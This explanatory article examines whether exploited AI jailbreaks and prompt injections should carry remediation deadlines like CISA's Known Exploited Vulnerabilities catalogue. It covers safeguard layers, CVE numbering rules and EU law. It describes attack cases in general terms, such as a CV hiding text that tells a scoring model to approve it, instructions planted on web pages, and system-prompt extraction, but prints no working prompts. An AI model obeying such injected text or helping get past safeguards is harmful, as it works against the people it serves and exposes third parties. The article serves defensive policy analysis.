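# Remediation deadlines for jailbreaks that are already being exploited

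## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and software patches

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past the safeguards meant to prevent its harmful use. In a related attack, prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the interests of the person or organisation it is working for. Specialists discuss both largely in terms borrowed from computer security, where flaws are named, scored and patched.

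When CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has evidence that attackers are using a software flaw, it can add the flaw to its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which sets dates by which federal agencies must deal with it. Jailbreaks have no settled equivalent. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. The statement came at the end of a suspension of its model Claude Fable 5 that a reported jailbreak had triggered. Whether a jailbreak that people are already using should carry a deadline depends on how closely it resembles a software flaw, and so on what happens between a user's request and a model's answer.

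### From request to answer

The developer of an AI model is the company that trains it and usually runs it for users. The best-known models are hosted, which means they run on computers the developer owns or rents, and users reach them through a website, an app or a programming interface.

The developer first decides who may use the model. In June 2026 Anthropic released two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

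A user types a request, and the service combines it with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user usually does not see. The system prompt comes from the developer or from a deployer, an organisation that has built the model into its own product or work. The model receives the system prompt, the request and any document or web page it has to read as one run of text. It produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, predicting at each step what is likely to come next.

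Whether a model refuses a request depends largely on the safety training its developer did before release. People rate sample answers, and the training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the answers they prefer more likely. Developers also collect attacks that have worked and train the model to resist them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), a survey of the field, judges this effective but incomplete, because a developer needs specific examples of a failure before training against it.

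Unlike safety training, which is part of the model, safety classifiers are separate AI systems that check requests and outputs and block those they judge harmful. Anthropic reports in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that the first version of its classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computing. In the newer design, a lightweight probe of the model's internal activity screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which looks at the request and the answer together. This reduces the extra computing to about 1%.

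When a classifier flags a request, the service can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation to steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the model from answering, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). With Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because classifiers make mistakes in both directions, Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but also blocks more ordinary questions from programmers.

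Account monitoring works more slowly. Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and looks across the summaries for misuse that isn't apparent from any single message. It also watches social media and hacker forums for people discussing such misuse. Users it catches may get a warning or lose their accounts.

"Safeguards" covers all of these layers, and security people call stacking them defence in depth. Some layers are easier for a developer to change than others. A system prompt is text that someone can edit. A classifier is a smaller system that the developer can retrain without touching the main model, whereas new safety training means altering the model itself. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter, the only one of these layers in the files is the safety training, and the person who downloads them can train it away.

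### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get past the model's safeguards. For example, a developer might train a chatbot not to give away the endings of detective novels. A user asks who the murderer is, gets a refusal, and rephrases the question in odd ways until the chatbot answers. Developers worry about users getting instructions for a weapon in the same way. Any harm usually falls on somebody outside the conversation.

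Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unblock. Anthropic describes minor jailbreaks that reach only into the safety margin, narrow ones that unblock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones, where a single technique unblocks a wide range of the behaviours the safeguards are meant to stop. In June 2026 the company, assessing its own product, said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to then was minor and that nobody had found a universal one.

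Prompt injection needs a third person. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so. The applicant never had access to the recruiter's system, and the recruiter did nothing unusual. The attack works because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's data in the single run of text described above, with no built-in boundary between them.

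Attacks on a model can do more harm when the model can do more. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) discusses assistants that browse the web, access a user's other apps and help buy things. It describes an attack in which someone plants text on a web page before the user's assistant visits it. OpenAI classes this as social engineering, which also includes phishing emails.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who can help with the defence and which measures work. The victim of an injection wants the vulnerability fixed, while a jailbreaker wants the harmful answer and has no reason to report how they got it. Banning accounts helps somewhat against jailbreakers but very little against someone who has no account and has only written a web page. A deployer can reduce the harm from prompt injection by limiting what the model can access, but this does not stop a user who only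 wants a piece of text.

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. David C's CV case is often called "indirect" prompt injection, which suggests a direct kind in which users type the instructions themselves. Official records also blur the distinction. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public dictionary of types of software flaw, has an entry for prompt injection, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, whose editors caution that jailbreaking may have a different root cause. Twenty-nine records of specific vulnerabilities referred to the entry by November 2026. In one, from 11 November, a logged-in user can get a product's chat assistant to reveal its hidden system prompt. Because the attacker is the user, this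 case is closer to a jailbreak despite its label. The record lists it as medium severity, but Anthropic says in a follow-up post on Fable 5's safeguards that it does not try to prevent such disclosures and publishes its system prompts itself.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use to cause harm. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, often a short program. A patch is a change to installed software that corrects the flaw.

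Another of those 29 records, CVE-2026-123653, shows all three. CVE is the public system that gives each known software vulnerability its own identifier. This record concerns DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source program built around a language model. The flaw is in one function of one file and affects versions up to 2.52.0. An exploit is public. Version 2.53.0 fixes the flaw, and the record identifies the exact code change. Although this is a prompt injection flaw, it is in the ordinary software around a model, so a programmer could find the faulty function and rewrite it.

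After a flaw is discovered, users remain at risk until the vendor has written a patch and they have installed it. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US standards agency NIST, note that a vulnerability can become public days, weeks or months before its patch is ready, and that a product the vendor no longer supports will never get one. Once a patch is available, an organisation may have to wait for a scheduled outage, test the patch, or update other programs that depend on the patched one. Makers of safety-critical equipment sometimes forbid customers to update until testing and certification are complete. Rushing is also risky, because an untested patch can break the system it was meant to protect.

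While they wait, users can protect themselves in other ways, such as isolating the vulnerable machine behind a firewall. Souppaya and Scarfone class both this and patching as "mitigate", but anyone setting a deadline needs to distinguish them. A fix removes the flaw, while a mitigation leaves it in place but makes it harder to exploit or less harmful.

The developer of a hosted model both devises a fix and deploys it, much as the vendor of any online software does for its customers. When Anthropic replaces a classifier on its own platform, the new one handles the next request and customers don't have to download anything. This removes most of the delay between a fix being ready and being in use. The KEV catalogue mainly addresses that delay, since its deadlines bind the agencies that use software, not the companies that write it.

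The developer still has to find a change that stops the technique and check what else the change does, which may well be the harder part. Anthropic says that no software is immune to vulnerabilities, but that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. As a developer, Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but David C, who works for a government agency and has no model to sell, is at least as pessimistic about prompt injection. He thinks it may never have a complete remedy, as older injection flaws do.

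Even when the developer hosts the model, deployers have to build and update part of the defence against prompt injection, because they write their own system prompts and decide which mailboxes and databases the model can reach. For open-weight models, both delays return in full, because the developer can publish a better version but users can keep running the old one.

### What a deadline presupposes

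A remediation deadline is the date by which an authority requires a listed flaw to be fixed or mitigated. To set one for a jailbreak or a prompt injection technique, the authority would need five things, most of which already exist for software flaws.

1. A flaw that someone can name. The DeepSeek-Reasonix record points to a product, a range of versions and a function. A jailbreak is a way of putting a request, and it is unclear how much rewording turns one jailbreak into another.

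2. A severity. Not every flaw deserves an emergency. Software has a common scoring system for this, CVSS. Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks in 2026, worked out with industry partners, because no agreed one existed.

3. Proof of exploitation. CISA's assessment of the DeepSeek-Reasonix flaw lists a proof of concept, which means that somebody has demonstrated an attack. The KEV catalogue requires evidence that attackers are using the flaw. With a hosted model, much of the evidence of that kind is in the developer's own logs.

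4. An available fix. An order to install version 2.53.0 is easy to obey and easy to check. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, so an order to fix one might have to mean something weaker, such as a block that works nearly every time.

5. A party that the authority can bind. For software in government offices this is the agency that runs it. For a hosted model the obvious candidate is the developer, a private company that may be in another country. An open-weight model may have thousands of people running copies of it, and the developer that released it has no way to change those copies or even to find out who has them.

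## How deadlines for exploited software flaws work

Since 2021, the US government has set deadlines for fixing exploited software flaws through binding operational directives, which are compulsory orders to federal civilian agencies. CISA writes and administers these directives under a power that Congress gave the Secretary of Homeland Security. They don't cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems.

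Directive 22-01 created the KEV catalogue in November 2021. On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced that directive with Directive 26-04, which keeps the catalogue but changes how much a listing matters.

### Getting into the catalogue

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires three things for a flaw to be listed: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and a clear remedy.

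Software vendors, open-source projects, research groups and others volunteer to assign CVE identifiers, each for an agreed range of products. CISA's catalogue excludes any flaw without an identifier, even if many attackers are using it. CISA has listed flaws in software that people use to build AI applications, but these were ordinary coding errors with CVE identifiers.

The evidence has to show that somebody ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Failed attempts count, including attempts against a honeypot, a decoy computer that defenders set up to attract attackers. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines, security research and published proofs of concept do not count. CISA doesn't consider how easy a flaw would be to exploit, so even a flaw that any beginner could use stays off the list until someone tries it on a real target or a decoy.

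Most of the evidence comes from security companies, researchers and other governments, and some from CISA's own work on break-ins. According to the questions and answers in CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the agency meets anyone who reports exploitation to it directly to review the evidence. It accepts a vendor's word that attackers are using a flaw in the vendor's own product. It traces news stories and other companies' press releases back to their original sources, and if doubts remain, it makes an internal note and waits for more evidence. Once it has the evidence, it updates the catalogue within 24 hours. An old flaw can be listed because of past attacks even if none are going on now, since attackers may return to it and CISA does not assume that agencies have retired their old products.

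The remedy is usually an update from the vendor. If an agency cannot update the product, for example because the vendor no longer supports it, the remedy is to take it off the network. CISA regards mitigations and workarounds as temporary measures that are better than nothing while people wait for a patch. It withdraws an entry only if the vendor's update causes a worse problem than the flaw, and restores the entry once the vendor fixes the update.

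### The two-week rule

CISA created the catalogue because agencies had far more flaws than they could fix, and severity scores were a poor guide to which to fix first. A CVSS base score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. Attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities, by CISA's count, and many flaws with "critical" scores had never been exploited outside a laboratory. But some of the most damaging attacks had chained several flaws with medium or low scores.

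Directive 22-01 therefore required agencies to put the exploited flaws first. They had two weeks to deal with each one, or six months if its CVE identifier dated from before 2021, and CISA could shorten either period when it saw a grave risk to the government. CISA granted no waivers. An agency that couldn't patch a machine in time had to remove it from the network, either by isolating it or by unplugging it. If a commercial cloud company ran the affected system, it had to report its progress to the agency, which remained answerable to CISA.

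Agencies also had to report their progress, in most cases through a shared dashboard. SecurityWeek notes that the directive set no penalty for missing a deadline, so the compulsion was fairly mild for a rule that people often call mandatory patching. It depended on one part of the government being able to see which flaws the others had not fixed.

Two weeks is also slow compared with how quickly attackers act. CISA found that attackers use 42% of the flaws they exploit on the day of disclosure, half within two days and 75% within 28 days. A deadline triggered by evidence of exploitation can only reduce the number of victims after the first ones, and many of those have already been attacked by the end of two weeks. By May 2026 CISA was setting some deadlines shorter than its two-week default. ExecutiveGov's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Push Federal Agencies Toward Faster Vulnerability Patching*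 reported that several recent entries had three-day deadlines and that officials were discussing a shorter window for the catalogue generally.

### Directive 26-04 and its four questions

In CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the agency's stated reason for hurrying is that attackers' use of AI may further narrow the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks on people who haven't installed it. The directive followed a presidential executive order on AI by about a week. It covers every flaw with a CVE identifier, listed or not, and the deadline depends on four yes-or-no questions:

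- Can untrusted people reach the affected machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets and preparing the exploit to delivering and running it?
- Does the attacker gain total control of the software (or see everything on the system), or only partial control? A method that yields total control only on rare, chance occasions counts as partial.

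Only the first question, exposure, depends on the machine, so an agency may have two deadlines for the same flaw, a short one for its public web server and a longer one for an internal computer. Agencies have to work out exposure for themselves. CISA says it publishes the answers to the other three questions for every CVE, but Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* found official ratings of automation and control for only 45.8% of them. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells ratings for CVEs that lack official ones.

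The four questions produce 16 combinations, which the table below condenses from *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. This guide by CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, reproduces the directive's timelines in full.

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
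|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed machine | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| In KEV, unexposed machine | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Not in KEV, exposed machine | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not in KEV, unexposed machine | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

Summaries of these tiers in the trade press and on vendors' sites do not always match the table. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a security company's guide, puts every listed flaw that gives total control into the forensic tier. CISA's table gives such a flaw 14 days if the machine is unexposed and the attack is hard to automate. Under the table, a flaw that meets three or more of the four criteria has a three-day deadline.

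A KEV listing still shortens the deadline more than any other single factor. On its own, it sets a limit of 14 days, whereas exposure alone or automation alone sets 60, and with total control alone the fix can wait for the next scheduled upgrade. But a listing is no longer necessary for the shortest deadline. A flaw that lets attackers take over exposed machines automatically gets three days even if nobody has been caught using it. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) quotes Jen Easterly, who led CISA when it created the catalogue, making the case for this kind of change. She argued that for widely used products facing the internet, defenders have less and less time to wait for confirmed exploitation before acting. The official scheme closest to a deadline for exploited jailbreaks has therefore begun to treat exploitation as one of several reasons for urgency.

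ENKVA's security newsletter *CISA's BOD 26-04 rewrites the KEV patch clock* (2026) explains that the deadline is counted in calendar days from when CISA lists the flaw or the agency finds it on a machine, whichever happens first. The deadline can change after the count starts. If a listed flaw gives total control but is hard to exploit automatically, an agency that takes the affected machine off the internet has 14 days instead of three. A new KEV entry shortens the deadline.

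The forensic check is needed because a patch does not remove an intruder who has already used the flaw. Lawyers at the firm Covington describe CISA's recommended schedule in Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Within two hours of the listing, an agency decides whether the check applies and calls in its response team, which sets up communications outside the possibly compromised network. Within the first day, the agency copies the contents of the machine's memory, which are lost when the power goes off, and only then installs the patch. It also begins to contain the affected systems, taking care not to destroy evidence or alert the attacker. On the second day, it searches the evidence for stolen data, hidden access and movement to other machines. By the end of the third day, it should have a written report and a decision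 on whether to escalate.

Agencies had to revise their policies immediately and their procedures within 60 days. The full set of deadlines takes effect on 7 December 2026, 180 days after the directive was issued. CISA set short deadlines on individual listings before that date. In late October, for instance, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported on a Tuesday that agencies had until Thursday to patch exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

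### The Ivanti Sentry listing

One of the first flaws to get a three-day deadline after the directive was in Ivanti Sentry, a gateway between employees' mobile devices and their organisation's systems. The flaw, CVE-2026-10520, lets an attacker without an account run commands on the machine with full administrative rights. Ivanti published its advisory on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and the security firm watchTowr published a working proof of concept on Wednesday. CISA listed the flaw on Thursday, with a deadline of Sunday 14 June.

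SC Media's *CISA gives agencies 3 days to patch maximum severity Ivanti vulnerability* reports that the official ratings classify the exploit as automatable and as giving an attacker total control. The flaw is also in the KEV, so it meets three criteria regardless of exposure. Every agency with a vulnerable copy of Sentry must therefore fix it within three days and do a forensic check, and disconnecting the machine from the internet doesn't change the deadline. If CISA had not listed the flaw, agencies would still have three days to fix an exposed machine, but 60 days to fix an unexposed one.

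The listing therefore made the most difference to machines that outsiders could not reach. This is slightly odd, because CISA's own entry describes the flaw as exploitable when the machine is reachable from outside and no management software controls it. An intruder already inside the network might also be able to attack an unexposed machine. But a scheme with four yes-or-no questions will sometimes produce results like this, and a more finely graded one would be harder to apply in three days.

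Ivanti said that nobody had successfully attacked a customer, and that the listing was based on attempts against honeypots, decoy machines that often have risky settings a real installation should not have. An attempt on a decoy still counts under CISA's definition. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines, found 19 exposed copies of Sentry on the Wednesday, two of which already had a backdoor. That looks like successful exploitation, although it isn't always possible to tell from an outside scan whether a machine is a customer's or a decoy.

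According to the newsletter ENKVA, four of the five flaws that CISA listed between 11 and 16 June had three-day deadlines. The fifth, in a Cisco network management product, had a two-week deadline, which ENKVA attributes to the attacker needing to log in first.

Whether agencies can meet the deadlines is uncertain. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that at one large agency only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day window, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* quotes both. They may both be right, because Butera was counting every flaw on an agency's machines, and newly listed flaws are a tiny part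 of that total. CISA is counting on staff having time for the 1% if they can put off the 60%. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and points out that they assume a patch exists. The accompanying guidance does not cover flaws without a patch.

Other governments also want fast action on exploited flaws. Indian guidance from May 2026 sets a target of 12 hours, which is not a legal limit.

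### Deadlines that press the vendor

CISA's directives bind agencies as customers, and an agency that uses a hosted AI model can stop using it but cannot patch it. The deadlines may still reach contractors, because Directive 26-04 tells agencies to review their contracts. FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, has firmer requirements for cloud companies. A notice from FedRAMP (2026) makes new rules on handling vulnerabilities compulsory for certified services from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. After that, a provider that does not follow them loses its certification and, presumably, a good deal of government business. A developer that sells a hosted model to agencies can come under these rules as a cloud provider.

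FedRAMP is also more flexible than the catalogue about how a provider deals with a flaw. The provider does not have to remove the flaw completely if mitigation stops attackers from automating the attack or reaching the flaw from the internet. It can also miss the KEV deadlines if it has valid technical reasons. But it must assume that attackers can automate any exploit unless it has evidence that they can't. Rules like these would suit a product whose flaws are easier to contain than to eliminate.

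Private researchers have set deadlines for vendors for much longer, though they have no legal power to enforce them. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys new flaws from independent researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days for a patch. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw. When the time runs out, they publish the flaw, which alerts the vendor's customers to the risk but also informs any attackers who didn't already know. Google first argued for the seven-day limit in 2013, on the grounds that each further day of secrecy about a flaw under attack means more compromised computers. Publishing at least lets people protect themselves by switching off a feature or temporarily not using the product.

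The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, turns part of this into law for manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of an actively exploited vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. From 11 December 2027, they must also remediate vulnerabilities "without delay", normally through free security updates. Fines for breaking either set of duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

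The Act therefore sets strict deadlines for reporting an exploited flaw but doesn't specify a number of days for fixing it. This was probably sensible, because a company can always report what it knows within 24 hours, but nobody can tell in advance how long a particular repair will take.

Whether the Act covers a hosted AI model depends on how people access it. Software that people use only through a website is a service, and the Act generally doesn't cover services on their own, so a model used in a browser is probably outside it. But a product includes its "remote data processing", meaning processing that the manufacturer designed, or had designed under its responsibility, and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A developer's own phone app is a product and can do very little without the model it connects to, so the Act probably covers the same model when it runs behind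 the app. A model that another company rents for its own app is harder to classify, because the app's manufacturer did not design the model.

Even if the Act covers an AI system, a jailbreak of that system may not count as an actively exploited vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and does not mention jailbreaks. It counts a vulnerability as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the permission of the system's owner. A prompt injection that takes over someone's assistant could fit that wording fairly easily. The wording fits less clearly when a paying customer jailbreaks a chatbot, because the customer has permission to use the system, though not in that way.

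### Whether the deadlines work

Organisations fully remediated only 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which CISA officials cite and CyberScoop quotes. The median time to full resolution was 43 days; it had been 32 a year earlier, according to Heaton (2026) in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*.

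These figures are weak evidence against deadlines because they describe organisations in general, while CISA's directives bind only federal civilian agencies. For everyone else the catalogue is advice, so a company that took 43 days to fix a listed flaw had usually missed no deadline. Full remediation is also a demanding measure, since an organisation that has patched nine of its ten machines has not met it. The figures do suggest that publishing a list of exploited flaws, on its own, leaves most of the remediation undone.

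The directives look more effective when agencies are compared with other organisations. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security by examining their internet-facing systems, reported in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) that federal agencies were more likely than others to meet CISA's dates. It also found that the median time to remediate a flaw was 174 days if it was listed and 621 if it was not. Bitsight's 174 days and Verizon's 43 come from different data and methods, so the difference between them is not evidence of progress.

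The deadline may not be the reason for the agencies' better record, because agencies differ from private companies in other ways. CISA scans their systems, sends them alerts and tracks their progress on the dashboard, and any of these might speed up patching without a deadline. The agencies may also have had larger security teams than the average organisation in the comparison.

The gap between listed and unlisted flaws, 174 days against 621, must be partly due to how CISA chooses which flaws to list. CISA lists a flaw only if attackers have used it and a clear remedy exists. Organisations have the most reason to fix these flaws and the best means of doing so, and many would presumably have fixed them sooner even without the catalogue. Bitsight's medians cannot show how much of the gap this explains.

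Verizon's year-on-year decline is also hard to interpret, because organisations may have become less diligent or may have had more to patch. CISA's officials lean towards the second explanation, saying that AI has greatly sped up the discovery of flaws and that defenders were already struggling. If they are right, the same deadline could be helping as much as before even though the totals are getting worse.

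A better test would compare similar flaws that had different deadlines. Under Directive 22-01, agencies had six months to fix a flaw with an identifier from late 2020 but two weeks to fix one from early 2021, although the flaws might not have differed much. If agencies fixed the second group much faster and private companies fixed both groups at about the same speed, the deadline would be the most likely cause of the difference. The 2026 table allows similar comparisons, such as between flaws that narrowly qualify for the three-day deadline and flaws that narrowly miss it.

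Even that would measure only how fast people patch, while the deadlines are meant to prevent break-ins. If half of the flaws that attackers use are exploited within two days of disclosure, an agency can meet every deadline in the catalogue and still patch too late. The new directive includes a forensic check because this happens.

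## What would count as one jailbreak in a catalogue

An agency with a deadline for CVE-2026-10520 knows it must find its copies of Ivanti Sentry, and it can check afterwards that each one is patched. A jailbreak is harder to list, because the next user can reword it and the developer may change the model from week to week without renaming it. Before setting a deadline for a jailbreak, an authority would have to decide what a single catalogue entry covers.

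### Four possible units

Suppose a user of the chatbot that won't give away the endings of detective novels gets the murderer's name by asking in an odd way. A catalogue could list the exact prompt, the technique that makes it work regardless of the wording, or a whole class of similar techniques. Or it could list the product's weakness, which is that this chatbot, as of a certain date, gives away endings to people who use this technique.

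| Unit of the entry | A user rewords the prompt | The technique works on several developers' models | The developer updates the model under the same name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | New entry each time | One entry, but each developer needs its own status | Easy to retest, but a pass means little |
| Technique | Same entry, if people agree that it is the same technique | One entry, but developers finish at different times | Entry stands, and each model needs a new test |
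| Class of techniques | Same entry | One entry for the whole industry | Entry probably never closes |
| Weakness of one product | Same entry | One entry per product | Entry stands, and that product needs a new test |

The exact prompt is the worst basis for a deadline, because a developer could comply by blocking one sentence, and users would get round the block by changing a word. The prompt is still useful as evidence, since a researcher can send it to the developer to try. However, the same prompt can produce different outputs, as the security company Zafran points out. *CWE-1427*, the prompt injection entry in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, recommends running each test several times and testing again whenever the model's weights change. Outsiders often can't tell when the weights have changed.

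A class of techniques is too broad to count as one entry. An order to fix prompt injection within 14 days would require solving an open research problem, and no developer could close the entry alone.

Researchers usually think of jailbreaks in terms of techniques, and a technique is a sensible unit for a warning. It is less suitable for a deadline, because one developer may block the technique within a day while another never replies to the report. The same entry would then be closed for one company and open for another.

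That leaves a weakness in one product, which seems the best unit for a deadline because one company is responsible for it. Entries for different products could share the name of the technique, so that a developer who saw a rival's entry would know to test its own model. This approach requires more entries and more testing for each, because someone has to try many rewordings, and keep trying them after updates, to find out whether the weakness is still there.

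### How the CVE rules would count jailbreaks

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, settle some of these questions for software. Numbering authorities, the organisations that assign CVE identifiers, may not refuse one solely because the product is an AI system or runs in the cloud. A record must name an affected product, but it can specify the affected versions by date as well as by number. Records can also carry a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. An unannounced update to a model is therefore no formal obstacle to assigning an identifier. EchoLeak, a prompt injection flaw in a hosted Microsoft assistant, has a CVE number.

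A numbering authority counts two problems as separate vulnerabilities if a vendor could fix each without fixing the other. A programmer can often tell by reading the code, but a developer who retrains a classifier learns only afterwards which prompts the new version stops. Ten jailbreaks may then look like one flaw or ten, depending on how broad the retraining is. The rules' default is sensible here: when in doubt, assign a single number. Rewordings of one jailbreak would therefore usually share an entry.

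When several products are affected, the default is the opposite, and each should get its own number unless the products are known to share the vulnerable code. Rival developers train their own models, so a jailbreak that worked on models from five developers would normally get five numbers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a jailbreak that defeated its safety training would be one flaw in both, while one that slipped past a classifier would affect only the products that use that classifier. Applied this way, the CVE rules would come close to giving each product's weakness its own entry.

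Prompt injection falls under a further rule, which covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality. If there is a secure way to use that functionality, each insecure implementation gets its own number; otherwise they all share one. If no assistant built on a language model can be secure against injection, the whole problem would therefore get a single number, which could never have a useful deadline. But if deployers can make an assistant safe by limiting what it can reach, each assistant without those limits would get its own number. Numbering authorities have in effect assumed that deployers can do this, since they have filed separate records for individual products.

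### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability at all

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of something, or as conditions that allow a breach of a security policy. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon has not leaked anyone's data and is still running normally. It has breached a security policy only if the developer's rules about harmful content count as one.

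An even greater difficulty is the Program's rule, clarified in the August revision, that getting past "inherently imperfect detection" should not count as a vulnerability unless the detection method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Safety classifiers are imperfect detectors, as their developers admit, so an ordinary jailbreak that gets past one would probably not qualify for a number. The case for giving a universal jailbreak a number is stronger, because a classifier that one technique can defeat across a wide range of harmful requests is arguably ineffective against anyone who knows the technique.

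NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and publishes models, wants to keep models out of the CVE system. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE numbers are for discrete weaknesses that somebody can fix. It says that a model responding to a jailbreak is applying its weights as trained and that any model is open to such attacks, so a number would give users nothing to act on. NVIDIA compares the model to a database that runs a malicious query as instructed, where the fault lies in the application that passed the query on. It allows one possible exception, for a model backdoored through poisoned training data, because people can identify and avoid the poisoned file.

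This is persuasive for a file of weights but less so for a hosted product, in which the model is only one part. NVIDIA itself blames jailbreaks on applications that fail to detect or limit hostile queries, and a hosted chatbot is such an application. By that reasoning, a jailbreak of Fable 5 could be a flaw in Fable 5 even if it is not one in the underlying model.

Developers may not want to assign a CVE number to a jailbreak. OpenAI is the numbering authority for its own products, and its policy excludes jailbreaks, which have separate reporting channels (OpenAI, 2025). It also generally doesn't number problems on its own servers, because it reserves numbers mainly for software it distributes. This exclusion isn't quite final, because the CVE rules give the vendor only the first chance to number a publicly disclosed flaw. If the vendor declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a more senior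 body in the CVE Program must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it decides that one does, it must have another authority assign the number within a further 72 hours. A researcher could use this route for a published jailbreak, but would still have to overcome the rule on imperfect detection.

In January 2025 a CVE Program working group was still drafting a position on AI for the CVE Board (2025). By October the group had a draft playbook on when flaws in AI products should get CVE numbers, and it told the Board that most problems arise in the applications of models, not in the models themselves. The Program's more recent work addresses a different problem, the large number of ordinary software bugs that AI is finding. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let AI companies number bugs they discover in other people's software. The pilot's record requirements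 include a repository or download and preferably a range of released versions, and they would be hard to meet for a hosted model.

Numbering a jailbreak would not commit anyone to treating it as urgent. Speakers at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July stressed that the system names flaws and does not rank them. One of the main sources of rankings is NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and standardised product names to CVE records, but it cut back this work in April 2026. Much of the detail in a new record now depends on the organisation that assigned the number. For a jailbreak, this would often be the developer, which has the best information but also the most reason to play the problem down.

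### What the existing catalogues record

The Common Weakness Enumeration lists prompt injection as CWE-1427. The entry gives general advice on prevention, but it doesn't track repairs to any product or set any dates. It treats prompt injection as a kind of command injection, an old type of flaw in which a program passes an attacker's text to something that carries out commands.

In April 2026 the same editors published a list of 17 types of weakness that matter for AI products. Thirteen are general software weaknesses that also occur in products without AI. According to a note in MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses. The unit problem arises here too, because a jailbreak technique is an attack, and often nobody can identify the weakness in the model that lets it work.

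The closest thing to a public entry for a jailbreak is a pair of 2025 notes from CERT/CC. *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* covers a jailbreak of one product. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* covers two techniques that worked, with almost the same wording, on products from several developers. One technique affected eight products, and the other affected seven of those eight.

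CERT/CC gave the second note a single number, VU#667211, with a sub-number for each technique, and recorded each vendor's status separately under each sub-number. This design suits the problem because a technique keeps one identifier while developers deal with it at different speeds. To support a deadline, it would need only a date for each status.

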